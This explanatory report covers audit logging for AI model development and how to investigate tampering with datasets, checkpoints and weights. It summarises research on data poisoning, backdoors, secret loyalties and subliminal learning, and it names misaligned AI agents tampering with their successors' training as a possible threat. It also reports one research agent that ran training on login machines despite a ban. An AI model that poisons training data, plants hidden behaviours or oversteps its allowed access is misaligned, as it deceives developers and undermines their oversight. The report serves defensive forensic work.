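# Audit Logs of AI Model Development and Their Use in Investigating Tampering

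## What a model-development audit log is and what it is for

An organization keeps an audit log, a time-ordered record of who did what to which system or file, so that others can check it later. Each entry describes one event, such as a login, a job launch, a configuration change or a release. When an organization develops an AI model, the files that matter are the training data, the code, the settings and above all the weights, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the finished model behaves. Such files are called artifacts.

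An audit log is useful mostly after something has gone wrong. If a model starts giving strange answers or a training run keeps failing, the developer has to find out whether someone interfered or the cause is an ordinary bug. The Alan Turing Institute's *Model Development Audit Trails* lists such investigations and regulatory review among the uses of these records. It also lists drawbacks: a large project can produce terabytes of logs and stored dataset versions, the contents may reveal trade secrets, and the extra tooling can slow developers down. Developers therefore choose what to record, usually long before anyone knows what an investigator will need.

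### From raw data to a released model

Several systems handle a model before its release, and each can keep its own log. When people log in to start work, an identity provider checks their password, key or token and confirms their identity to the other systems. OpenAI used Microsoft's Azure Entra ID for this in 2024, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*. Programs then collect text and images and write them to storage, which can log each file that someone reads, adds or deletes. Engineers keep the code that filters this data, and later the training code, in a repository that records the author's name and the time of every change.

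Developers run training through a job scheduler, the program that divides a cluster's machines among its users. Slurm is common on supercomputers and Kubernetes on cloud systems. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on an openly documented family of Swiss models, describes using 256 nodes, or servers, for the model with 8 billion parameters and 512 for the one with 70 billion. Every job ran in a container, a package of software that the node loads at the start. For part of the campaign, the team had only night and weekend slots, and it changed the schedule at short notice. A single training run is thus a series of jobs that stop and restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. Each restart is an event, and someone could substitute a different file at that point.

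The next stage is fine-tuning, which is more training on smaller, chosen datasets, for instance to make the model follow instructions. The developer then configures the model by writing a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before every conversation. A new system prompt can change the model's behavior without changing the weights, so OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a guide from a software-security foundation, advises developers to keep system prompts under version control and restrict who can edit them. A model registry holds the approved versions of the model, and a serving platform loads one of them to answer users. *Beyond Pre-Training* (2026) describes a managed serving platform for the first Apertus models. It has been running since September 2025 at a computing center that operates Slurm and Kubernetes side by side, though the storage the two systems will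 share was still unfinished.

No single log covers this whole path. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes the information as typically scattered across tracking tools, build logs, configuration files and email threads, so reviewers struggle to put together one timeline.

### One log entry, taken apart

The US standards institute NIST publishes *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually cited as SP 800-53, a catalogue of safeguards for all kinds of computer systems. Its control AU-3 requires an audit record to establish six things: what type of event occurred, when it occurred, where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people, programs or objects involved. The current wording is in *Audit and Accountability (AU)*, a page from FedRAMP, the US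 government's program for approving cloud services.

For example, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, includes a sample log entry in its documentation for SageMaker, a service on which customers train and run models. The entry comes from CloudTrail, the service that logs customers' requests, and records that a user named "intern" registered a model.

| AU-3 element | Content of the sample entry |
|---|---|
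| What happened | CreateModel, for a model named ExampleModel |
| When | January 2, 2018, 15:23:46 UTC |
| Where | The SageMaker service, in the region us-west-2 |
| From what source | Network address 127.0.0.1 (a placeholder) |
| With what outcome | Success, to judge by the new model's identifier in the response |
| By whom | The user "intern", with the identifier of the access key |

The distinction between "where" and "source" is not sharply defined. Open Security Architecture's *AU-03 Content of Audit Records*, which reproduces NIST's guidance, puts network addresses under "where" and uses user or process identifiers for the source. The classification matters little as long as the log contains the data.

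The entry's description of the model is a more serious weakness. It identifies the model's container only by an address ending in "kmeans:latest". The container's maintainer can move the "latest" label to a new version at any time, so nobody can tell from the entry which software the model ran on. The entry also doesn't identify a weights file. AU-3 covers any computer system and has no element for a dataset version or a checkpoint, although an optional extension lets an organization add its own fields. NIST is preparing versions of its controls for AI, including one for AI developers, but in October 2026 the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, offered only a concept paper and an annotated outline.

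Recording hashes of the container and the weights in the entry would close the gap. A hash function such as SHA-256 takes a file of any size and computes a short fingerprint from it, usually written as 64 characters. The example in AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* begins 9bb6196f. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single character gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second file that matches. An investigator could compute both hashes again years later and compare them with the entry. A match proves that a file has not changed since it was hashed, but not that it was sound at the time. If an attacker poisoned a dataset before the developer hashed it, the hash will still match.

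### Identities and permissions

The name "intern" in the sample entry comes from authentication, the step in which a person or program proves who it is, here with an access key. Authorization is the separate decision about what that user may do, such as whether interns may register models. The difference matters in an investigation because a thief with a stolen key passes authentication as someone else, while a malicious employee passes both checks under their own name and leaves entries that look like normal work.

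Many of the names in such a log belong to service accounts, which are identities that programs use and no human uses directly. NIST (2026), in its draft outline for one class of AI systems, refers to limiting access rights for "users, services, models, and pipelines". AI agents complicate the log further. In the experiment behind *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an AI agent edited code, submitted training jobs to Slurm, interpreted the results and wrote its own log entries. The researchers had forbidden it to train on login machines, but it did so once, and they then added a script that blocked training commands outside a Slurm job.

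### Experiment trackers

Most machine-learning teams already keep detailed records in an experiment tracker, which differs from an audit log because the people running the experiments control it. *Twelve quick tips for designing AI-driven HPC workflows* (2026) recommends automatically capturing settings, dataset versions, code versions, random seeds and results for every run, so that researchers can tell which configuration produced a given result. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, object that authors decide what to log and which runs to share, and can modify the logs before sharing them.

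Weights & Biases' *Track user activity with audit logs* lists "run deleted" and "artifact deleted" among the actions its audit log covers. If a researcher deletes a run from the company's widely used experiment tracker, the deletion is recorded in this separate log, which only the organization's administrators can fetch. An investigator wants both records. The tracker may hold the curve that shows a model suddenly getting worse, and the audit log may show who made a change around that time.

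Developers can also build a tracker to resist gaps in its records. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026) describes a system that writes a marker file before each training run and deletes it only after the result has gone into a permanent ledger. If the run crashes, the marker remains and forces the system to record a "failed" entry at the next start. The paper distinguishes between whether every attempt appears in the ledger and whether each entry holds enough evidence for someone to inspect the attempt.

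### Why a model needs the record more than other software does

When someone tampers with ordinary software, a programmer can read the change by comparing two versions of the code. A trained model can't be checked this way, because it learns its behavior from data and the result is an enormous table of numbers in which no line corresponds to an instruction like "insert a security hole when the customer is a bank". This difference is central to the argument of *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The report cites an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behavior in models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Reading the training data may not reveal the tampering either. In another attack the report discusses, a language model that had a full description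 of the attack still failed to filter out the poisoned samples.

Some tampering, such as adding random noise to the weights, makes the model's error jump. A developer who has logged the error at each checkpoint will notice the jump, which would otherwise be missed. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about an attacker who trains a poisoned model elsewhere and substitutes it for the real one. Hashes of the approved weights would reveal the substitution at release. They are much less useful during training, because the weights change at every step and there is no fixed value to compare with. Saving the complete state at each step would solve this in principle, but Banerjee and Aarne expect it to overwhelm storage.

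Investigators can examine the model itself instead of its audit log. Methods that look inside the weights can reportedly often find hidden behaviors that ordinary testing misses. But investigators still need the log to find out who put those behaviors there.

### Sabotage, subversion and four kinds of attacker

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks by their aim. In model sabotage, the attacker makes the model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. Standard tests will usually detect this. In model subversion, the attacker makes the model work for them. The mildest form is a political slant, which evaluators can find by asking enough political questions. A more serious form is a backdoor, a harmful behavior that stays dormant until a trigger phrase or situation appears. The most serious is what Banerjee and Aarne call a secret loyalty, where the model schemes for the attacker across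 many situations without a trigger.

Banerjee and Aarne named four kinds of attacker. They thought states were the most likely, given their budgets, their stock of unpublished software flaws and their history of similar operations. They rated insiders as moderately likely, including employees with a grievance, a cause or a foreign recruiter. Executives particularly worried them because they can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. They thought terrorist groups were also moderately likely to try, but less likely than states to succeed and mostly limited to crude poisoning of public datasets. The fourth kind is a misaligned AI agent, a system whose goals differ from its developer's and which might tamper with the training of its own successor. They judged that models probably could not do this yet but might soon. They wrote before the Hugging Face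 breach of 2026, after which OpenAI began to expand its security logging, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

These attackers would leave different traces. A foreign intelligence service using an engineer's stolen password appears in the log as the engineer. An insider appears under their own name, doing things they have permission to do. An AI agent may appear as whichever person or service account it works for. Someone who plants text on public web pages never logs in. The developer's own program downloads the poisoned text, and the log can record at most its address and download time.

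### Three questions for any case

When investigating suspected tampering, it helps to ask whether any system recorded the action, whether the action can be tied to an actor, and whether the record can be trusted. SP 800-53 has controls that correspond to each question. Under the default settings of common systems, the answer can easily be no.

Under controls AU-2 and AU-12, an organization selects the events to log and makes its systems log them. Kubernetes can record who did what on a cluster, but Kubernetes' *Auditing* warns that it logs nothing unless an administrator supplies a policy file, and that in one common mode it drops events when they arrive faster than it can pass them on. CloudTrail logs the creation of a training job by default, but not operations on the data itself. According to AWS's *Logging Feature Store operations by using Amazon CloudTrail*, a customer who wants to know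 who added or deleted records in SageMaker's store of training features has to turn that logging on. Entries also expire. AU-11 leaves the retention period to the organization, and CloudTrail's standard history covers 90 days, whereas the developer in the fictional attack that opens Banerjee and Aarne's report takes nine months to discover that its coding model is compromised.

Tying an action to an actor is harder, and official rules require it less often. AU-10 requires "irrefutable evidence" that a particular individual, or a process acting for one, performed an action. FedRAMP assigns AU-3 to its Classes B, C and D, but AU-10 only to Class D, which has the longest list of controls. Logs in everyday use can also fail to identify the person. Until September 2022, log entries from SageMaker's notebook environment identified only the role a user had taken on, which colleagues often share,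 according to AWS's *Now track user identity for API calls from Amazon SageMaker Studio* (2022). Customers can now add the user's name, but this does not work in shared workspaces, according to AWS's *Logging and monitoring*. For AI agents, Datadog, a monitoring company, has started to log the agent and the person it acts for in separate fields, though not yet for all of its own agents.

AU-9 addresses trust in the record by requiring that logs be protected against unauthorized access, modification and deletion. CloudTrail has an optional feature for this, which hashes each log file and issues a signed list of the hashes every hour. Each list also contains the signature of the previous one. Hash chains and Merkle trees are more general forms of the same idea. According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, a customer can use these lists to detect a changed or missing file,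 provided that someone turned the feature on beforehand and someone later runs the check. The guarantee covers a file only from the time CloudTrail delivers it, so a file can pass the check even if an entry names the wrong person because an intruder used a stolen key.

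## What to record, by the Brown University scheme for language-model audit trails

The AWS entry in the previous section had no field for a dataset version or a weights file. Ojewale and two other computer scientists at Brown University built their scheme, published in January 2026, around links to both. They propose one time-ordered record for the whole life of a language model. Entries carry identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment (the particular installation that serves users). An investigator could follow these identifiers from a bad answer back to the training data and the people who approved it.

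Ojewale and colleagues motivate the scheme with two invented cases. In one, a bank's chatbot steers a customer toward an unsuitable mortgage. In the other, a hospital notices late follow-up on abnormal test results after its doctors start using an assistant that drafts their notes. Neither case involves an attacker. They wanted to hold organizations accountable for ordinary decisions, and their list omits some of what someone looking for sabotage would need.

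### The five stages

| Stage | Events | Fields | A question the record can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | New dataset version; start of a large run; release of a checkpoint | Source, collection method and license of each part of the data; filtering and deduplication rules; training settings; test scripts and benchmark versions | Which data went into the released weights? |
| Choice of base model | Selection of the model; handoff to a specific application | Name and version; where the model came from; license; intended and excluded uses; responsible team and owner | Which model did the project start from, and who chose it? |
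| Adaptation and evaluation | Fine-tuning run; change to a prompt, search index, tool or safety rule; evaluation; decision to release | Dataset version and permission to use it; origin of human feedback; code version; settings; hash of the weights; test results and their scope | Is the model that passed the tests the one that someone approved? |
| Deployment | Start and completion; change of settings or audience; rollback | Model version; time and place; version of the surrounding application; prompt template; guardrails; who can modify the system | What was live when the bad answer appeared? |
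| Monitoring | Requests and responses; guardrail alarms; incidents; redeployments | Time and scale of use; hashes or redacted text; who handled an incident, on what evidence, with what decision; retention policy | When did the behavior change, and what did the developer do? |

Pretraining is the first and longest round of training, on a huge body of text. Ojewale and colleagues ask for settings detailed enough to reproduce the run. They point to OLMo, an open model whose developers described its data, filters and training settings at length, and suggest turning such reports into entries that software can search. The scheme is weakest against tampering in the middle of the run. It covers the history of released checkpoints, and the events they name include saving a checkpoint but not loading one, so a job that restarts from a substituted file may leave nothing unusual in the record. Logging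 the hash of the loaded file at every restart would close this gap.

Many companies start from someone else's model, so the second stage records which one. A version name can be as unreliable as the "latest" label in the AWS entry. For a downloaded model, a hash of the weights identifies the exact version. A customer who uses a model only through the provider's servers has no file to hash and depends on the provider's records.

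A developer can adapt a model by fine-tuning it or by changing things outside the weights, such as the prompts, the documents it can search and the tools it can call. Ojewale and colleagues treat each of these as a file with versions, so every change has an author and a time. They also include human feedback, where people rate a model's answers and the developer trains on the ratings. This often involves a reward model, a second model that learns to predict the ratings. The reward model needs its own log entries because tampering with it would indirectly alter the main model.

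At deployment, the scheme records only the few low-level settings that could explain a change in behavior. It also records who can modify the system or roll it back, which gives an investigator a first list of people to ask about.

After release, the hospital could compare the date of each prompt change with the date the delays began. A match would only be a lead because, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge, the trail shows the order of events and not their causes. Every redeployment has to cite a reason, a new evaluation and an approval, so one that cites none of them deserves a closer look.

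### Why approvals belong in the same log

Engineers' tools already record many technical events but often omit whether anyone agreed to them. Ojewale and colleagues therefore add records of three kinds of human decision. An approval authorizes something, such as using a dataset or releasing a model. A risk waiver permits a departure from the usual rules for a limited time or purpose. An attestation, in their usage, is a person's statement that something is true, for example that the license covers this use of the data. Each entry identifies the person responsible and the dataset, model or deployment concerned, and gives the reason, any conditions, and references to supporting documents.

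Approvals may be the most useful part of the log in a tampering case, since an insider's technical entries look like normal work. Suppose an engineer starts a fine-tuning run at night on a new dataset. If the log contains approvals, the investigator can look for one for that run without first questioning colleagues who may be involved. Software can also check for missing approvals. Ojewale and colleagues suggest a stricter profile for high-risk uses, under which no deployment could be completed without prior approval.

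An approver can still be deceived, and an executive who is the attacker can approve the work personally. An approval should include the hash of the weights, because one that covers only "version 1.2" will seem to cover any file that someone later stores under that name.

### Emitters, store and auditor's interface

An emitter is a small piece of code that sends an entry to the log when something happens. Developers attach emitters to tools they already use. An emitter in the training program sends an entry when a run starts, when an epoch (one pass through the training data) ends, and when the program saves a checkpoint. Other emitters run in the release tools and in the server that handles users' requests. For human decisions, a command-line program prompts the person for the required fields.

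All entries go to an append-only store, where programs can add entries but can't change old ones. Each entry includes a hash of the previous entry, so changing an entry later breaks the chain. Companies that won't show each other their logs can publish signed pointers. A pointer gives the location of an entry and a few harmless fields, such as a model version and the hash of a file. A hospital could then check that its supplier's entry refers to the same model without seeing the training data.

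The auditor's interface reads this store. It lets an auditor check the chain, filter the entries by model, dataset or deployment to get a timeline, compare two releases, and export a selection as evidence. Each export can create its own entry, so the log also shows who looked at what.

Every entry has the same core fields: an entry number, a time, the system, the actor, the event type, the three identifiers, a free-form "details" field, the two hashes and an optional signature. The core has no separate field for two of the six elements in NIST's control AU-3, the source of an event and its outcome. A developer who wants to record which machine a command came from, or that an attempt failed, has to use the details field.

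Ojewale and colleagues also wrote a small open-source Python library, llm-audit-trail, to show that the design works. An engineer can attach it to Trainer, a widely used training tool from the AI company Hugging Face, with only a few extra lines of code. The library writes one line of text per event to a file. A verification function recomputes the chain and gives the position of the first mismatch. The researchers describe the overhead as modest but give no measurements of running time or storage, and they leave studies with real auditors to future work.

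The library also records less than the design specifies. The fields listed for its training emitter are settings such as the learning rate and random seed, the output folder, and the latest test scores. The design adds the code version, the dataset version and the hash of the model. When an engineer registers a dataset, its hash is optional. The approval program prompts for the owner's name, but a typed name is weak evidence of who entered it unless login records support it.

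### An example: from a dataset to a live model

The invented entries below use the scheme's event types. They record a bank fine-tuning a mortgage assistant and releasing it to some of its web customers. Each real entry would also contain the hash of the previous one.

| No. | Time | Event | Actor | Identifiers | Details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | March 3, 09:12 | DatasetRegistered | Data service account | Dataset transcripts-v4 | Customer-service transcripts; file hash a41f… |
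| 2 | March 4, 14:30 | Approval | Head of data | Dataset transcripts-v4 | For fine-tuning only; file hash a41f… |
| 3 | March 5, 18:02 | FineTuneStart | Training service account, for engineer A | Model mortgage-1.2; dataset transcripts-v4 | Base model hash e90b…; code version 5d0c…; settings |
| 4 | March 6, 03:47 | CheckpointSaved | Training service account | Model mortgage-1.2 | Weights hash 7c1e… |
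| 5 | March 6, 10:15 | Evaluation | Test service account | Model mortgage-1.2 | Weights hash 7c1e…; passed test suite 9 |
| 6 | March 9, 11:20 | Approval | Risk officer | Model mortgage-1.2; deployment web-pilot | Weights hash 7c1e…; 5% of web customers |
| 7 | March 9, 16:05 | DeploymentCompleted | Release service account | Model mortgage-1.2; deployment web-pilot | Weights hash 7c1e…; prompt template 31 |

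In April, an investigator asks which data and whose approval produced the live model. Four queries answer this:

1. Filter by deployment "web-pilot" and take the latest DeploymentCompleted entry. This is entry 7, with model mortgage-1.2 and weights 7c1e….
2. Filter by model "mortgage-1.2" and find the checkpoint with that hash and the run that produced it. Entries 4 and 3 lead to the dataset transcripts-v4.
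3. Filter by dataset "transcripts-v4". Entry 1 gives the origin of the data, and entry 2 shows that the head of data approved it.
4. Filter for approvals of mortgage-1.2. The risk officer approved the release in entry 6, almost five hours before the deployment.

The investigator should then hash the weights on the server. If the result isn't 7c1e…, someone replaced the model after March 9, or the release entry was wrong from the start. If entry 6 contained a different hash from entry 7, the bank would have deployed a model that the risk officer had never approved. If entry 6 were missing, someone would have either skipped the approval or failed to record it, and the investigator couldn't tell which from the log alone.

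Entry 3 in the example contains the dataset's name but not its hash, so if someone edited the file on March 5, after the approval and before the run, all seven entries would look the same. The training program should recompute the dataset's hash when it starts and add it to the entry.

### What a security investigation needs in addition

The Brown scheme records the filtering rules in outline. Banerjee and Aarne, who write about attackers, want an entry for every modification, filter and transformation that a developer applies to the data before it reaches the model. If poisoned text turns up later, investigators can use these entries to work out which step let it in or introduced it.

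They also want a log of changes to the data filters, because an attacker who can't get poisoned data past a filter may try to weaken it by replacing it with a less accurate version or poisoning its training data. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one person authorize each update. They also suggest planting samples that a working filter should catch. If the developer logs the results of these tests, an investigator can use the date of the first miss to estimate when the filter went wrong.

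For deployment, their list includes who approved the model, what testing took place and how the model should behave. The Brown scheme covers most of this, but it asks for the approved scope of use rather than a description of expected behavior. Banerjee and Aarne add that someone should independently check that the deployed model matches the approved checkpoint.

For synthetic data, which one model writes to train another, the log needs a field that the Brown scheme doesn't mention. Banerjee and Aarne want it to record which model generated each sample. In subliminal learning, a model with some trait writes harmless-looking text, and a second model trained on that text picks up the trait. This happens only if both models descend from the same base model, so investigators could use a record of the generating model to identify which samples to suspect.

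An investigator with a good record of the data can also examine the data directly. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to secretly favor one politician, then had an AI monitor read 100 conversations sampled from the training data at each of three poisoning rates. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, the monitor gave its highest warning to 7 conversations, 5 of which were poisoned. At 6.25% it gave that warning to 5, of which 3 were poisoned, and at 3.125% to 3, of which 1 was poisoned. Black-box tests, which only question the finished model, found nothing unless the tester already knew the politician's name. To repeat such a search after an incident, a developer must have kept the exact dataset that the training run used.

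### Records for single training samples

Knowing the dataset version may still leave an investigator with trillions of words to search. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They calculate that an attacker would need to supply only 287 million poisoned tokens, or 0.00029% of the total, even against a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. They therefore want the source address and download time recorded for data from the web. An investigator who has found one poisoned page could then look up everything else from the same site.

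*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) describes FG-Trac, a system that goes further by following each sample through training. It keeps five logs. The first links each person in the data to a pseudonym, a hash of the person's identifier. The second records whether a sample was used for training or testing. The third, for models that combine several kinds of input, records how much weight the model gave each kind. The fourth holds contribution scores, and the fifth links all of this to times, model versions and training events.

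A contribution score estimates how much one training sample helped or hurt the model's answer on another. During training, each sample pushes the weights in some direction, called its gradient. FG-Trac takes the gradients of both samples at several saved checkpoints and adds up their products:

score of sample *j* for sample *i* = Σ<sub>c</sub> ∇ℓ(θ<sub>c</sub>, s<sub>i</sub>) · ∇ℓ(θ<sub>c</sub>, s<sub>j</sub>)

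Here θ<sub>c</sub> stands for the weights at checkpoint *c*, ℓ for the model's error on a sample, and ∇ for the gradient. The score is positive if both samples push the weights in the same direction. In one test, a picture of a deer scored between 8.85 and 12.14 for the other deer pictures it helped most, and about −1.6 for pictures of frogs, cats and horses. An investigator could use the method in reverse by starting from a suspicious answer and ranking the training samples that supported it.

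Chen and colleagues timed training with and without FG-Trac. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small pictures, an epoch took 9.47 seconds with FG-Trac and 9.31 without, an increase of less than 2%. The model's accuracy hardly changed. After 100 epochs the log took up 1.2 gigabytes, over six times the size of the uncompressed pictures. On two sets of brain scans, from 871 and 582 people, with a more complex model, FG-Trac made an epoch take 2.5 and 2.9 times as long.

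These models are much smaller than a language model. FG-Trac's picture log takes about 200 bytes per picture per epoch. At that rate, a billion documents read once would need 200 gigabytes, which a large developer could easily store. The contribution scores would be harder to scale, because the computation they need grows with the number of samples multiplied by the number of weights and checkpoints. A developer of a large model could probably compute them only for a few suspicious cases.

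FG-Trac also depends on its operator's honesty. Chen and colleagues assume that the logging code works as designed, and they do not consider operators who deliberately bypass it. If an insider fed extra samples to the model through a script without the logging code, the record would omit those samples but still look complete.

### What developers log today

Common practice is far from either scheme, at least in open-source projects. In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) studied 85 machine-learning projects on GitHub. They sorted a sample of 340 logging statements, the lines of code that write to a log, by content.

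| Content of the statement | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No metric, mostly debugging messages and general information | 249 | 73.2% |
| Training settings | 48 | 14.1% |
| Model performance | 17 | 5.0% |
| Model weights | 15 | 4.4% |
| Unclear | 11 | 3.2% |

All the projects used software libraries for privacy, fairness, explanation or security, so their developers may have been more careful than most. Foalem and colleagues were looking for metrics and didn't count how many statements recorded a user, a dataset version or an approval. Some of the debugging messages might help an investigator, for instance by showing which file a program opened, but a developer who wrote them to fix bugs had no reason to protect or keep them.

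The researchers also wrote to 2,735 contributors to these projects and got 22 replies. All 22 agreed that a log should include performance and training settings, and 20 said they already tracked measures such as accuracy. One said that logging in their organization did nothing for responsible AI "because the top-down commitment is missing". The response rate was 0.8%, so the survey is weak evidence about developers in general, but its results are consistent with the code sample, in which people mostly logged what helped them build the model.

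### Volume, privacy and trade secrets

Ojewale and colleagues expect a busy system to generate millions of entries, most of them from users' requests after release. Training and configuration produce far fewer, so a developer short of storage could keep every dataset version, approval and configuration change for years and delete most of the request entries early. This would suit a tampering investigation, because a single change to a prompt may matter more than a million routine answers.

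Users' requests also raise the main privacy problem, since people type medical and financial details into chatbots. The Brown scheme allows the log to hold a hash or a redacted summary, with the full text in a separate store under stricter access rules. This protects users but limits what the log can prove, because an investigator can check a conversation they already have against its hash but can't recover one from the hash alone. In FG-Trac, which uses hashes as pseudonyms, anyone with a list of patients' identifiers could hash each one and see which appear in the log, unless the developer mixes a secret value into the hash. Ojewale and colleagues also warn against using the logs to surveil workers.

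Trade secrets are harder to handle because their secrecy is also a security measure. An attacker who knows how a data filter works can write poisoned text that passes it, so Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep their filters secret and divide the work so that few employees know the whole filtering process. They also want a log of every change to the filters, but a detailed log would be worth stealing. A developer can reduce the risk by recording only the filter's hash and the approver's name in the general log and keeping the code elsewhere. Outside auditors can then use the hashes to confirm that the approved filter was in use, but they can't judge how well it works.

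### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

Ojewale and colleagues present their scheme as matching the record-keeping rules in Article 12 of the EU AI Act. The article requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging over their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it reaches the market, and oversee its operation. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

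Article 12 thus covers how a finished system operates and doesn't require a log of who trained the model, on which data or with whose approval. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* says that current logs of this kind cover inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors, and argues that even this is too little where people and AI systems work together. The model version is the most useful of these for investigating tampering, because an investigator can use it to find the matching entry in a development log, if the developer kept one.

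The rules are not yet in force because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law in effect since July 27, 2026, postponed them. Article 12 will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that fall under the safety laws in Annex I. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By then the European standards bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

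## What SOC 2 CC6 expects of authentication records

Article 12 doesn't require a developer to record who logged in to its training cluster. Business customers may indirectly push the developer to do so, because many ask a supplier for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report before trusting it with their data. In the report, an outside accountant gives an opinion on the company's controls, the routines and technical barriers that keep its systems secure. CC6, the group of criteria on access, is the part of SOC 2 most relevant to the login records an investigator would want.

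### Who writes the report and what it covers

The company's management first describes the system it wants the accountant to examine. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the benchmarks for that description in its *2018 SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2025). The accountant then judges the controls against the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). A report on security alone uses the 33 "common criteria", numbered CC1.1 to CC9.2, of which eight make up CC6.

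A SOC 2 examination covers only the system that management describes, so a developer can have a clean report on its chatbot service even if the description leaves out the cluster that trained the chatbot. The accountant also uses the criteria to judge controls against the company's objectives, which are its commitments to customers and the requirements of the system. If a developer has promised to keep customers' data confidential but has promised nothing about who can alter its model weights, the accountant may have little reason to test how it protects the weights.

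A SOC 2 Type I report gives an opinion on the design of the controls at one date, and a Type II report also covers how well they operated over a period, often a year. Suppose a developer's rule is to close the accounts of departing employees on their last day. For a Type I report dated June 30, the auditor checks that the rule exists and would work if people followed it. For a Type II report on the twelve months to June 30, the auditor also picks people from the list of leavers and compares their last day with the time their accounts closed. Only the Type II report describes these tests and their results, so it is more useful to an investigator, who can learn from it which records existed during the period and where the auditor found exceptions.

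Under each criterion, AICPA lists "points of focus", short notes on what a good control usually includes. It revised these notes in 2022. The revision left the criteria unchanged, according to Drata, a compliance software vendor. The 2022 edition was still the one AICPA offered on November 1, 2026, according to Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*.

### The eight criteria

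CC6.1, the broadest of the CC6 criteria, requires software, infrastructure and system designs that control access to the company's protected information assets. Its first point of focus is an inventory of those assets. A model developer's inventory should include datasets, checkpoints, container images and system prompts, because an auditor who works from the inventory is unlikely to ask about a checkpoint store that isn't on it.

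Under another point of CC6.1, "persons, infrastructure, and software" should all prove their identity before they reach an asset. On a training cluster, programs submit jobs and move checkpoints around the clock, so they may log in far more often than the staff. A new program or machine should get a credential (a password, key or token) only after someone has registered, authorized and documented it. The company should withdraw the credential when the program or machine no longer needs it. It should also protect encryption keys from the time it creates them until it destroys them.

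The 2022 revision extended this guidance with new points on considering every type of access, including system and service accounts, according to EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022). Cloudaware, a cloud-management company, also lists a revised point on assessing new architectures. A developer that gives AI agents their own accounts on the cluster would have good reason to apply both.

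CC6.2 requires a company to register and authorize users before giving them access, and to remove their credentials when the authorization ends. Under the points of focus, the owner of an asset or an authorized custodian approves each new credential, and someone periodically checks the access list for people who shouldn't be on it. One of the 2022 points, as reproduced in Cloudaware's *CC6.2-3 Prevents the Use of Credentials When No Longer Valid*, is to have processes to "disable, destroy, or otherwise prevent the use of" credentials that are no longer valid. This is useful for tokens because deleting an engineer's account doesn't necessarily disable a token that the engineer created earlier and pasted into a script.

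CC6.3 covers what users can do after logging in. It is the criterion most relevant to insiders, who log in with valid credentials. The company grants, changes and removes permissions according to people's roles, taking account of least privilege and segregation of duties. Least privilege means that people get only the access their work requires. Segregation of duties means that nobody controls all the steps of a sensitive process. For example, the engineer who edits a data filter shouldn't also be able to approve the edit.

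CC6.6 concerns threats from outside the system's boundaries. Its points of focus recommend limiting what can pass through each channel, protecting credentials in transit, and requiring additional authentication when someone connects from outside. The last recommendation is the closest CC6 comes to requiring a second factor, such as a code from a phone or a hardware key. Another point of focus says the company should monitor firewalls and intrusion-detection systems for attempted break-ins. An engineer who connects from inside the boundary, or an attacker who already controls a machine there, may never face the additional authentication.

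The other four criteria matter less for login records. CC6.4 restricts physical access to places such as data centers. CC6.5 requires a company to make data unrecoverable before it stops protecting old equipment. CC6.7 controls the movement of information, which would include copying model weights to an outside server. CC6.8 covers unauthorized or malicious software, and one of its points of focus recommends detecting changes to software and configuration settings that might indicate it. Such a control could detect a covert change to a training script.

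### Whether CC6 requires a log

Neither the eight CC6 criteria nor their points of focus in AICPA's 2020 text mention logging. The word appears under CC7.2, where AICPA lists "logging of unusual system activities" as something a company's detection procedures may include.

A company wouldn't have to keep logs even if a point of focus mentioned them. The AICPA lets management adapt the points to its circumstances or replace them, and doesn't require anyone to assess whether the company has addressed each one. Kirkpatrick (2019), writing for an audit firm in *SOC 2 Academy*, also describes the points as "not requirements". The accounting firm AAFCPAs (2023) adds that a company can satisfy a criterion without having a control for every point.

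Other firms make the criteria sound stricter than they are. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* says the 2022 revision brought "new control requirements", which AICPA's text doesn't support. *SOC 2 CC6*, from the login software vendor Akku, says CC6.6 requires evidence of second factors for external access throughout the audit period. The criterion doesn't name second factors, but collecting this evidence is reasonable for a company that has chosen them as its control and wants a Type II report.

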